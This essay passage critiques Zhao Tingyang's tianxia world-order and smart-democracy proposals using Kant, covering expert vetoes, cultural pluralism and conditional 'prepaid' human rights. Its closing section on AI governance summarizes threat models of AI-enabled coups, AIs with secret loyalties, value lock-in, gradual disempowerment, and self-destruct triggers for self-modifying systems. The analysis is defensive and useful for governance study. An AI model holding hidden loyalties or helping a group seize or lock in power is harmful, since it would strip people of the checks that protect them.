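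Something similar has happened in Iran, where the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists, reviews laws and screens candidates. In 2001 voters re-elected President Mohammad Khatami with more than three-quarters of the vote. Parliament then passed his bill to limit the Council's power to exclude candidates. The Council rejected the bill in 2003, and the next year it barred more than 2,000 people from standing for parliament, including about 80 sitting members. The Council differs from Zhao's committees in important ways, because it judges whether laws agree with Islam and the constitution and its members are not scientists, but it too could vote on a limit to its own power.

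A body with a veto can sometimes be made to give it up. In 1911 Britain's House of Lords passed a law that replaced its veto over most bills with a power to delay them. It did so because the king had promised the prime minister that he would create enough new lords to outvote the law's opponents. Whether Zhao's committees would yield therefore depends on who appoints their members.

### Who appoints and removes the experts?

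When Hanafi asked who would nominate the experts, Zhao said he was afraid there was no perfect solution. He said he would go by reputation and mentioned leading scientists who have won important prizes. He admitted that a reputation can be undeserved but considered knowledge "certainly better than ignorance". Hanafi also pointed out that experts often disagree along political lines. Zhao expected them to have political leanings and hoped they would be honest.

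In his fuller accounts, Zhao restricts who may serve. In 2021 he required members to be at the forefront of human knowledge, hold no important government post and make their finances public. Anyone whose wealth increased without explanation would be disqualified. In his 2024 version, the public would inspect the members' finances. These are sensible rules against bribery, but they do not cover an honest member who is wrong. Zhao sets no length of service and names nobody who could dismiss a member for bad judgement.

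Choosing members by reputation could also make the committees self-perpetuating. Scholars owe their reputations largely to other scholars, who award prizes and decide what journals publish. The sitting members would be among the most eminent people in their fields, so they would have much influence over who might replace them.

A defender of Zhao can reply that many democracies already trust unelected experts. Central banks set interest rates, and constitutional courts strike down popular laws. But elected politicians usually choose the judges and the governors of the central bank. A legislature can also change the law that governs the bank, and in many countries voters or their representatives can amend the constitution after a ruling they dislike. Zhao's committees, by contrast, would have a vote on any such change.

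### Kant's philosophers and Zhao's experts

Smart democracy satisfies Kant's demand for separated powers, because the government cannot pass laws, the experts cannot propose them, and the public cannot enact them alone. But the experts make the final decision on what becomes law, and the public cannot correct them. Zhao told Hanafi that about 20 percent of his model comes from Plato's philosopher king. Kant's remark that power corrupts judgement applies here, since he made it to explain why philosophers should not become kings. He wanted rulers to let philosophers speak publicly, so that everybody could hear their advice and dispute it.

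Scientists outside the committees could still publish evidence that a decision was mistaken. Scientists often correct one another's errors in this way, which is the best reason to trust experts as a group. But a chemist's result loses its standing when other laboratories refute it, whether or not he admits the error, whereas a committee's veto stays in force until the committee changes its mind.

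Zhao's own account of revolutions also counts against the scheme. In 2021 he wrote that democracy's most distinctive advantage is that it makes violent revolution less likely. A government with full authority also bears full responsibility, so people may rise up after a disaster to hold it to account. Voters who choose a bad government have only themselves to blame, and they can choose another at the next election. But under smart democracy, the committees have the "ultimate power to determine public choices". If they blocked a plan that people believed would have prevented a famine, people would blame the committees but could not vote them out.

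His objection to Habermas also applies here. If losing an argument does not change people's hearts, then a committee's report, however well argued, will not win over the people whose plan it rejects. The experts could be right every time, and the authority might still lack the general acceptance that is supposed to make it legitimate.

Zhao could repair much of this without giving up expert advice. He could deny the committees a vote on proposals about their own powers or membership. On other matters, they could publish their reasons and delay a decision, as the House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year. The public could then vote again. People would have time to hear the experts and answer them, which is close to what Kant wanted. But this would work only if everyone were free to say that the experts were wrong. When Hanafi asked how smart democracy would relate to a liberal tradition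 that includes freedom of speech and association, Zhao replied that he would rather rely on intelligence built into the system than on claimed values.

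## Would individual freedom and cultural difference survive?

Zhao gave Hanafi no guarantee of free speech, but he promises that every people could keep its own culture. A world authority could keep that promise and still leave individuals without freedom. The Ottoman Empire let Christian and Jewish communities run their own schools and apply their own family law, so a great deal of cultural variety survived. Yet in 1843 the authorities in Istanbul beheaded a young Armenian who had converted to Islam and then returned to Christianity. Individual freedom does not guarantee cultural variety either. No American law stops the grandchildren of immigrants from speaking Italian or Polish, but most speak only English.

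Kant feared the loss of both individual freedom and cultural difference, but he offered less in defence of cultural difference. He relied on languages and religions to keep peoples from merging (8:367), so he valued them mainly as an obstacle to a universal monarchy. In a footnote on the same page, he calls "different religions" an odd expression, as if one spoke of different moralities. People may have different creeds and holy books, he writes, but only one religion can be valid for everyone. His argument is therefore not enough to show that a small people's language or faith should survive for its own sake.

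### Harmony and sameness

Ancient Chinese writers come closer to providing one. In a conversation that the *Commentary of Zuo* places in 522 BC, the duke of Qi praises a courtier named Ju as the only man in harmony with him. The duke's minister, Yanzi, replies that Ju merely agrees with him. Yanzi compares harmony to a soup, in which the cook combines fish or meat with vinegar, salt and plums, adding whatever is lacking and reducing whatever is too strong. A good minister, he says, likewise points out what is wrong with a plan the ruler likes and what is right about one he dislikes. Ju says yes whenever the duke does, which Yanzi compares to seasoning water with more water.

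In the *Discourses of the States*, another ancient collection, a court scribe named Shi Bo makes a broader version of the argument. He is explaining to a nobleman why the Zhou are in decline, and he blames King You for preferring people who agree with him. Shi Bo argues that different things produce something new when they balance one another, but that adding like to like produces nothing and eventually exhausts what there is. He points out that a single note makes no music, and says that earlier kings married outside their own clan and chose ministers who would argue with them.

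Yanzi's soup analogy is a strong case against uniformity, and it resembles Kant's praise of lively competition. But a soup has a cook, who decides what goes in and when a flavour has become too strong. Yanzi gives the duke a good reason to listen to his critics, but they have no recourse if he stops.

Zhao thinks "harmony" is a misleading translation of the Chinese word *he* (和). In the Berlin discussion that Zhao and colleagues published, he says that early political texts used *he* to mean compatibility among peoples or states. He prefers "compossibility", a term he borrows from the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. Things are compossible if they can all exist in the same world. For example, either of two religions might be able to convert all of humanity, but they can't both do so.

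Zhao wants tianxia to contain the richest collection of things that can exist together, as Leibniz thought the best possible world would. He calls his view compatible universalism and describes it as a way to fit different values together without giving any of them authority over the rest. He contrasts it with a one-sided universalism that he traces to the Christian idea of the pagan.

Much of this variety would come from the sub-states, which keep their own customs and values. But Zhao also wanted political institutions to follow one pattern at every level, and many peoples express their culture through their institutions. Among the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, of North America, clan mothers choose the chiefs and can remove them. In 1924 the Canadian government replaced the traditional council at Six Nations of the Grand River with an elected one. People there could still speak their languages,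 but Canada no longer recognized the form of government their culture had produced.

### Does tianxia convert people?

The political scientist William Callahan doubts that differences would survive under tianxia. In *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008), he argues that Zhao's order converts people who are different instead of respecting their difference. His evidence comes from Zhao's vocabulary, especially the verb *hua* (化), "to transform". Zhao's 2006 article describes the art of politics as turning enemies into friends and transforming the bad into the good. Callahan sees in this "a new hegemony that reproduces China's hierarchical empire" (quoted in Chu, *Whither Chinese IR?*, 2020).

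Zhao still describes politics in terms of transformation. He told the Berlin meeting that politics must be the art of turning enemies into friends. Souza (2023), in *Zhao Tingyang, Tianxia e Direitos Humanos* ("Zhao Tingyang, Tianxia and Human Rights"), quotes him as writing in 2021 that otherness can be transformed into a shared order of existence.

The word does not prove Callahan's point, because enemies can become friends without becoming alike. France and Germany made peace after 1945 and remained culturally distinct. But conversion can also happen without force. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Spanish friar, spent decades defending the peoples of the Americas against conquest, yet he wanted missionaries to persuade them to become Christians. A tianxia that attracted everybody peacefully could still greatly reduce the number of ways of life.

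Zhao's later assurances partly address this. According to Souza, he says that a country that does not join is a relationship in need of reconciliation, not an object to conquer or colonize. He also says that the Great Harmony, the ideal society Confucius describes in the *Book of Rites*, does not require one culture or religion. The first assurance covers countries that refuse, which his 2009 account did not. But a country in need of reconciliation is still a problem that someone should solve, so its refusal might not be accepted as final.

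Chu objects that Zhao, in replying to his critics, denies favouring a China-centred hierarchy but never clearly rejects such a hierarchy. Chu also thinks Zhao plays down or denies the ethnocentrism of ancient China and treats order as the highest political virtue. Zhao partly answered this complaint in Berlin, where he admitted that hierarchy and the dominance of the centre were faults in the old theory. But this does not answer Hun Joon Kim, another critic whom Chu quotes. Kim argues that, seen from the periphery, the voluntary submission of China's neighbours looks like a myth, and that it was really the result of "structural power".

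Chu mainly criticizes Xu Jilin, because Xu set out to free tianxia from ethnocentrism. Xu blames nationalism for much of the world's conflict. But he also argues that China suffered an identity crisis when Western pressure made it give up tianxia, and that it needs to recover the idea. Chu calls this a paradox. If losing its tradition did China so much harm, other peoples have little reason to exchange theirs for a Chinese one. Xu even writes that China bears Hegel's "World Spirit" and should take responsibility for the entire world.

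That passage is hard to defend, but Chu goes too far in arguing that even Xu's rejection of ethnocentrism is ethnocentric. Chu's reason is that only a civilization at the centre would think it had any ethnocentrism to renounce. By that standard, nothing Xu wrote could clear him. An idea can also be useful outside the country it came from, as Kant's plan for peace has been. Chu's better test is whether people on the margins of the old order would want the new one. They include China's ethnic minorities, women in patriarchal families, and Koreans and Vietnamese, whose governments the imperial court once regarded as vassals. Zhao defines tianxia by the agreement of all peoples, so he should accept this test, but he has no procedure for asking them.

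Guo Yi, a philosopher whom Chu also discusses, gives Callahan stronger evidence than Zhao does. Guo expects assimilation to turn the world's population into a "unified global nation", as he believes happened in China. Kant objected to universal monarchy partly because it would blend peoples in this way.

### Who chooses what can coexist?

A sincere pluralist still has to decide which differences an order can accommodate. Celikates asked who would define harmony, arguing that anyone who accepts many cultures must expect "deep pluralism", in which people disagree about the standards themselves. One side may then reject any definition fixed in advance. According to Zhao and colleagues, Zhao replied that harmony in his sense is a condition of existing together, not the value of any particular culture.

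This test rules out people who want to destroy their neighbours, since they reject coexistence itself, but it is less useful when people could coexist in several ways. On a large plain, herders can share the land with hunters or graze their animals on farmers' stubble, but farmers' fences drive away the game that hunters need. Herders are therefore compossible with either hunters or farmers, but the three groups are not compossible together. Zhao's wish for the richest collection doesn't settle the choice, because each arrangement contains two ways of life. Leibniz leaves the choice between possible worlds to God, who creates the best one, but Zhao would need an institution to choose between the hunters and the farmers, and the excluded group could challenge its right to do so.

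Pfannkuche suggested in Berlin that a large society should let regions have different laws and let people move between them. Hunters could have one plain, for example, and farmers another. He thought this would matter even more in a world state with no outside, because there would always be minorities whose aims and beliefs the majority ignored. But a region's laws may protect its majority at the expense of other residents.

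In Northern Ireland, for example, sex between men remained a crime after England legalized it in 1967, and many people there wanted to keep the law. Jeffrey Dudgeon, from Belfast, took the British government to the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled in his favour in 1981, and Parliament changed the law the following year, so protecting his freedom meant removing a local difference.

Zhao would face the same choice. He told Neuhäuser that tianxia must give every culture full room to develop and must respect every individual's human rights. When a culture's rules violate a person's rights, tianxia cannot honor both commitments, and Zhao does not say which should take priority.

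### Prepaid human rights

Human rights are "conspicuously absent" from Chinese discussions of tianxia, according to openDemocracy's *New Approach to Human Rights and China*, except as an example of Western cultural imperialism. Zhao has written about them since the 1990s. He rejects the idea that people have human rights by nature and can never lose them, and proposes what he calls prepaid human rights. The proposal, as he explained it in Berlin, has three parts:

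1. Human rights are conditional.
2. Everybody receives all of them at birth, in advance of doing anything to earn them.
3. Anyone who violates another person's right loses the corresponding right of his own.

Zhao reasons that someone who gives up the duty to respect a right also gives up his own claim to it. His example is a murderer sentenced to seven years in prison, which he thinks treats those seven years as equal to a whole life. As Souza explains, Zhao supports abolishing the death penalty only because justice does not require it. He does not think a murderer has an unconditional right to live.

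Prepaid rights answer an objection to Zhao's earlier theory. In a 1996 article, he already held that people who violate a right lose it, but also that only a person in the moral sense has human rights. Qiu objected in a 1997 reply, *Free Human Rights and "Laymanism"*, that a newborn baby has rights before it can have any duties.

Qiu also argued that moral standards vary so much that whoever applied them could take rights away arbitrarily, so he wanted the law to decide instead. But under his proposal, the law could still classify people as no longer human if they behaved badly enough, and a legislature with that power would be at least as dangerous to its critics as any moralist.

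Zhao defends his theory by claiming that duties entail rights but rights do not entail duties. This confuses two connections. If I have a right that you not rob me, you have a duty not to rob me, and your duty also entails my right. Zhao's defence needs a connection between my right and my own duty not to rob you. In *Two Philosophical Controversies about the Concept of Human Rights*, Gan argues that a human right concerns first of all what others owe the person who has it, whatever that person has done. He takes from Kant the idea that a right is a capacity to put others under an obligation.

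Rights can still require restraint from the people who hold them. Qiu quotes Thomas Paine, who heard French legislators ask for a declaration of duties alongside their declaration of rights. Paine answered that a declaration of rights was already a declaration of duties, since everyone who has a right must respect the same right in others. On this view, people do not lose their own rights whenever they fail in that duty.

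### The engineer and the dam

Suppose the world authority runs a large dam. An engineer who has long criticized the authority publishes evidence that the dam is unsafe. Thousands of people flee, and several die on the roads. The authority announces that her warning was false and that she violated the victims' right to life. Under Zhao's third rule, she would then lose her own right to life.

Zhao describes the loss as automatic, but somebody has to decide whether she was wrong about the dam, whether her report caused the deaths, and whether causing them in this way violates anyone's rights. Zhao names no court to decide these questions, so the authority might judge its own critic. It could also choose which right she had violated. Since she silenced nobody, a strict reading of the rule would leave her free to speak. But if the authority said she had violated the public's right to accurate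 information, it could claim she had lost her own right to inform the public.

Officials have made such accusations against people who turned out to be right. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about the disease later named Covid-19. In January 2020 police made him sign a statement that he had spread untrue information and severely disturbed social order. He died of the disease in February, and in March the police withdrew the reprimand and apologized to his family.

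Souza sympathizes with Zhao's theory but thinks he is mistaken about criminals. Zhao considers it too generous to give murderers and terrorists unconditional rights. Souza replies that these rights include a fair trial and protection from torture, and that they exist partly to keep courts from convicting the wrong person.

Her objection is even stronger when the right at stake is the right to a fair trial. Suppose the authority accuses a judge of denying defendants a fair trial. If he did, he loses his own right to one under Zhao's rule. But nobody can reliably find out whether he did without giving him a fair trial. At least the right to a fair trial has to be unconditional, or nobody can fairly apply the conditions on other rights.

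In 1996, Qiu reports, Zhao exempted justice from the conditions he placed on other rights, and held that everybody has a right to just treatment in every situation. If he restored that right and defined it as a right to an independent court, prepaid rights would look much more like ordinary criminal law, under which people lose some liberties after a conviction.

Kant partly agrees with Zhao about punishment. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:332), he writes that someone who steals from another steals from himself, and he wants murderers executed. But he insists that a court, not private judgement, must apply this principle of retribution. He also holds that even a convict keeps his innate personality, so others may not treat him merely as a means to their ends (6:331).

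Kant holds that a person's innate right to freedom does not depend on anything the person has done. It includes being beyond reproach until one has wronged somebody, and a person can appeal to it in a dispute over the burden of proof (6:238). The engineer would not have to show that she still deserved her rights. Kant adds that telling people one's thoughts, true or false, does not in itself take anything from them, because they can decide whether to believe it. That is too simple for a false alarm in a crowded theatre, where people may die before they have time to think. But the authority would at least have to prove that her warning was such a case.

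Rights also need someone to enforce them. Gan quotes the remark that rights without legal force are like a lamp that gives no light, and he hopes a world state will eventually protect human rights. A world authority could help people against their own governments, as the European court helped Dudgeon. But no court would stand above the world authority, so its own judges would have to be independent enough to rule against it.

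### Autonomy

Feger traced the problem to the idea of a person. He told the Berlin meeting that he wanted to draw the contrast between Kant and Confucian thought as sharply as possible. Kant begins with individuals who are free because they can act on a moral law they give themselves. We can attribute their actions to them and hold them responsible only because they are free. By Feger's account, Chinese tradition starts from relationships and relies more on rites and mutual concern than on laws.

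In the exchange that Zhao and colleagues published, Zhao accepts most of this. He explains that Laozi's list of units begins with the living person, followed by the family, village, state and world. This person has experiences and a moral character, but no political rights. Zhao had this lack of rights in mind when he agreed that Chinese philosophy should adopt a concept of autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself.

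Zhao's own theory of rights depends on individual freedom, because people can forfeit a right by what they do only if the action is really theirs. Suppose a soldier fires on a crowd because his whole upbringing has taught him to obey and he has never had any standing to refuse an order. Zhao's rule implies that the soldier has given up his right to life, which would be a strange conclusion if he never had a choice of his own.

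It is unclear how much autonomy Zhao would accept. He wants to add two kinds of categorical imperative, or unconditional moral command, to the one Kant gave individuals. One concerns what people must share to communicate, and the other concerns their relationships and includes his revised Golden Rule. He considers the command about relationships as necessary as Kant's, but he does not say which has priority when they conflict. Suppose a daughter refuses a marriage her parents have arranged. Kant's principle supports her, but under Zhao's rule neither she nor her parents should do what the other would not like.

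Zhao told Luise Müller that individual rights are important for everyone. But he complained that modern people hate having a dictator above them and are happy to be small dictators within the limits of their own rights. This is an odd description of the autonomy he had recommended to Feger, because a dictator rules over other people, while the daughter only wants to decide about her own life.

Feger's contrast may be too sharp. *Human Rights and Confucian Values* (Buljan, 2025) calls the opposition between Chinese and Western values a false dichotomy. Confucius said that one can take away an army's commander but not a common man's will, and the Chinese philosopher and diplomat P. C. Chang helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. So Zhao would not have to take the whole idea of autonomy from Europe. But even a prisoner can keep the strength of will that Confucius admired.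 To be free in Kant's sense, people also need laws that let them act on their own decisions and judges who will apply those laws to the ruler.

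## What would this mean for a global authority over AI?

Judges can restrain a ruler only if the soldiers and officials who carry out his orders respect the judges' rulings. AI could take over much of the work of those soldiers and officials, and Zhao lists AI among the problems that the upper layer of tianxia should handle. A world authority that controlled AI might depend on people less than any past government has.

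### Zhao on AI

In a 2019 discussion in Berlin, which he and colleagues published, Zhao said he could hear the footsteps of a new despotism that would rule through technology. He had already seen the internet magnify prejudice, rumour and hatred and leave everyone's privacy open to intrusion, disappointing people who expected it to become free and democratic. He argued that technology keeps advancing while political institutions fall behind, so the world needs a political system as large as the problems technology creates.

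In the same answer, Zhao named AI as one of tianxia's preconditions, and he repeated this in 2024. His world system therefore requires a technology that he also expects despots to use.

Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarizes an earlier essay in which Zhao set conditions for safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Energy would have to be almost unlimited, so that humans and machines did not compete for it. Designers would also have to build in a kind of bomb that destroys any AI system that tries to modify its own programming.

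Zhou writes in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao* that the idea of self-destruction returns in Zhao's 2022 book on AI. Zhao thinks the danger comes from a machine that becomes conscious of itself and rewrites its own rules. He adds that only a tianxia system could manage the world's technological risks.

A self-destruct mechanism might protect people from a disobedient machine, but it could also help a despot keep a machine obedient. Its effect would depend largely on who controlled the trigger. Suppose a ruler uses AI to watch his subjects. The mechanism would destroy the system if it began to change its goals, even for the better, so it would help keep the ruler's goals in place.

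By 2023 Zhao sounded more hopeful, telling Hanafi that super AI might one day work alongside human minds in smart democracy and that he hoped the combination would be less ideological. He sounded less hopeful in June 2026, when he recommended a book on superintelligence by the Fudan philosopher Yang Qingfeng. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that all the strategies for responding to superintelligence "have their shortcomings and may prove ineffective". These proposals are mostly about controlling machines and do not limit the people who would control the machines on the world's behalf.

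No global authority over AI exists yet. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, China Daily reports. In a July 2026 speech, China's president highlighted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Powell, *What Does Xi Jinping’s Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?*). On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

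### How an authority could fix its values

The philosopher William MacAskill popularized the term "value lock-in" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for a world in which one set of values governs for a very long time and nobody can correct it any more. One of his examples is China after the Zhou system ended. The First Emperor of Qin expected his dynasty to last ten thousand generations, but the Han soon replaced it. They made Confucianism the official doctrine, and it kept that position, with some interruptions, until the twentieth century.

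Even the Han's success was incomplete. From the fourteenth century until 1905, candidates for the civil service had to study the commentaries of Zhu Xi, a twelfth-century philosopher. But scholars such as Wang Yangming read the same classics and disagreed with him. Each generation had to learn the doctrine again, and some people changed it.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could remove this obstacle. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can do the work people do. Their argument has four main steps:

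1. Computers can store a detailed description of an institution's goals and keep it almost free of errors.
2. AI systems that understand and share those goals can apply them to new cases. If later systems seem to drift, the institution can compare them with stored copies of the originals.
3. Such systems do not age or die, so the institution does not have to rely on successors who may think differently.
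4. If the institution also has unrivalled economic and military power, nobody outside it can overthrow it.

They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

Copying can be very reliable when errors occur independently. Suppose an authority keeps three copies of its goals and always follows the majority. If each digit in each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong before the next check, the authority gets a given digit wrong only when at least two copies fail, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in a hundred million.

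Applying old goals to new cases is much harder than storing them. The US Constitution has protected people against unreasonable searches since 1791. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that tapping a telephone line from outside a house was not a search, and in 1967 it abandoned that view, although the text had not changed. An authority could ask an AI copy of its founders what they would have said. But the founders may never have formed a view on a new case, so two equally faithful copies could disagree. Developers also cannot yet reliably give an AI system exactly the goals they intend, so the authority might preserve the wrong ones.

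In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, MacAskill argues that several developments could make the effects of early choices last. He was answering sceptics who think these effects fade with time. If people stopped ageing, for example, a ruler might never need a successor. Groups that settled distant star systems might also find them easy to defend, so whoever arrived first could stay, even without a world authority.

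Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical about superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect that people can keep control of AI, and they oppose confining it to a few trusted organizations because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Their argument does not rule out lock-in, but it is a good reason not to create an institution that could cause it.

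Kant's argument against unchangeable creeds in *What is Enlightenment?* (1784) also applies to value lock-in. He asks whether a body of clergymen could bind itself by oath to such a creed and so remain guardians of the people forever. He answers that this contract would be void even if the highest power confirmed it. One age may not prevent the next from extending its knowledge or correcting its errors, and he calls the attempt "a crime against human nature" (8:39). By this standard, value lock-in would be wrong even if everyone alive had agreed to it.

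Zhao has his own reason to oppose it. He told the Berlin meeting that Chinese thought prefers things to remain imperfect, because that leaves them room to adapt to unforeseen changes, whereas perfect things are fragile. He calls this view "imperfectionism". But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that could be rigid without being fragile. Zhao could not count on such an institution to break if it were bad, so he would need a rule that keeps it open to change.

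### Soldiers, migrants and experts

In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to seize the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, because a small group could use machines in place of the people it would once have needed. They worry about systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable AI. Among other precautions, they want developers to build AI that refuses to help with coups, and outsiders to look for hidden loyalties.

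These precautions would be important for a world authority, since no foreign army could come to its subjects' aid. The Zhou army ratio would no longer help, because six divisions against three is a useful limit only if raising another division takes a long time. A force of machines would depend on chips, factories and electricity, and could grow much faster. Zhao gives world-scale energy problems to the upper layer, so the centre might be able to change the ratio by deciding who gets electricity for their data centres.

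AI also weakens Kant's own safeguard, which is that a ruler with rivals needs the wealth that free people produce. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve citizens partly because they need their work and taxes, and that AI could end this need. Rulers of some oil states already have less reason to bargain with taxpayers because they can live on oil revenue. If machines produced most of the wealth, a ruler could keep up with foreign rivals without allowing citizens more freedom.

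If machines did the work, migration would put less pressure on rulers. A badly governed sub-state would lose little when people left, because it would not need their labor, and other sub-states would have less reason to admit them. People might still be free to move under the world constitution, but they would depend more on their hosts' goodwill.

AI could also prolong the kind of totalitarian world government that Caplan feared. A founder's successors may lose faith in his system, but AIs that share his goals might keep enforcing it after everyone else has stopped believing in it.

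Zhao's remark that all human beings are weak needs revising too. He told the Berlin meeting that this weakness had allowed people to develop civilization, and especially reason, which they could use to resist despotic power. The leaders of an authority with AI would still be mortal, but they would no longer need other people to carry out their orders, and that need is the weakness that best protects their subjects.

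Economic growth could make this domination look generous. Suppose AI increases total wealth from 100 to 1,000, with the ruler's wealth rising from 90 to 940 and his subject's from 10 to 60. The subject is six times as rich as before, so the change counts as a Confucian Improvement. But the ruler could still veto any reform that would leave him worse off, and his subject would have fewer ways to make him reconsider.

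The two expert committees of smart democracy would no longer be a useful double check if both followed the same AI system. Zhao hopes that AI will help them, and it probably could, since no scientist can read everything relevant to a world law. But the second committee is useful as a check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each would approve one harmful plan in ten. If they judge independently, both will approve only one in a hundred. If both follow an AI system that approves one harmful plan in ten, both will approve one in ten. Whoever trained that system would in effect control both committees' decisions.

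The members might also become worse at noticing its errors. Zheng (2025) warns in *Social order in age of artificial intelligence* that people who misuse AI tools damage their own intelligence. The committees could write down their own judgement before consulting systems from different developers. This would help, although systems trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes.

Zhao wants to judge whether a government has the people's hearts by observing social trends instead of counting votes. AI could help by looking for such trends in billions of messages, but it could also change what people think, which Zhao already accuses the powerful of doing. An authority that used AI for both purposes could manufacture the evidence of its own legitimacy.

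### Who gains more from the technology?

Fang expects rulers to exploit new technology more readily than citizens do. An observation by Zheng, a political scientist in Shenzhen, supports this: AI's technical capability and control are highly concentrated, while its users are scattered. He compares the result to a society of herders and flocks in which AI gradually becomes the sheepdog. He proposes that the government lead in shaping the new order. This might protect people from companies, but it would leave control concentrated.

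Fang also quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer on American democracy, who observed that a despot does not ask his subjects to help him govern and is satisfied if they have no wish to. AI could make that indifference more comfortable if it managed people's affairs so well that they saw no reason to ask who was in charge.

But AI could also help citizens with some of the difficulties that Fang describes. AI translation would let people discuss world laws in their own languages, which partly answers Debray's question about the language of a global constitution. The villagers whose well runs dry could ask an AI assistant which clause on groundwater was responsible and how many other villages had complained. An assistant could compare each new version of a law with the last, which would make it harder for rulers to change the basic principles unnoticed.

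Some evidence suggests that AI can help people deliberate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues describe an AI mediator, named after Habermas, that read the opinions of people in small groups and drafted statements the whole group might accept. Participants in Britain preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their groups became less divided. This is weak evidence against Zhao's view that better debate cannot change what people value, although agreeing on a statement is easier than giving up a religion.

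The experiment does not answer Fang's main doubt, because the researchers recruited the participants, whereas people in a world state would have to want to take part. AI could reduce weeks of reading to a few minutes, and more people might take an interest. But if the authority supplied the assistant, it could also decide what the villagers learned about their well. The villagers would therefore need assistants from developers that the authority could neither license nor shut down at will, much as readers need newspapers that the government does not own.

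### The danger of having no authority

A world without such an authority would have its own dangers, and Zhao's argument about harm to outsiders is strongest here. Suppose a company expects to gain 10 from releasing a powerful AI system, with a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do 10,000 in damage to the world. The expected damage is 100. If the company would bear only a hundredth of the damage, its own expected loss is 1, so it gains by releasing the system although the world as a whole loses. Even a careful company might release its system if it expected a less careful rival to release one first.

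States have similar reasons to hurry. The article in China Daily warns against an arms race and argues that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everybody will require cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues add that competition could take power from people even if nobody seized it. A company that replaced its workers with AI would outcompete one that did not, and a government that relied on AI would outmanoeuvre one that waited for its citizens to deliberate. Each step might be sensible for whoever took it, but together they might leave human wishes with little influence.

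Zhao has not worked out what to do about companies. Christian Neuhäuser pointed out in Berlin that more than two-thirds of the 200 largest economic entities are companies. He asked how tianxia could come about if companies resisted it, and how it would control them. Zhao replied that the question was important but that he had not studied companies enough. This is a serious gap in a plan for governing AI, because companies build most of the leading systems.

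Competition might also produce a world authority, even if states refuse to create one by agreement. The rivalry among the Chinese states ended when Qin annexed the others. If one state or company gained a decisive lead in AI, it could take control of the rest without their consent, which is close to what Kant meant by universal monarchy.

There are also options between an all-powerful authority and none. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international body that would own or control all dangerous atomic activities. No state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has much less power. It inspects nuclear facilities that states continue to run, and reports violations to the UN Security Council. The agency lacks the power to rule the world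 with nuclear weapons, but it also could not stop North Korea from testing one in 2006.

An inspectorate for AI could similarly check large data centres and dangerous experiments without owning the most capable systems. It would be less able to stop a determined cheat, and AI software is easier to copy and hide than uranium. But its narrow task would give it fewer opportunities to impose its values. In Zhou's account, a significant use of tianxia would be for a global authority to limit "any high-risk behaviors". That power is far too broad unless someone else decides what counts as high-risk, since a government could easily call an AI assistant high-risk for helping people criticize it.

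Kant's argument against binding later generations suggests a time limit as well. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. The powers of an authority over AI could also expire on a fixed date unless the peoples of the world renewed them. But if the authority's own machines guarded the borders and counted the votes by then, it could ignore the date. So member states would have to keep some computing power and some armed forces outside its control from the beginning.
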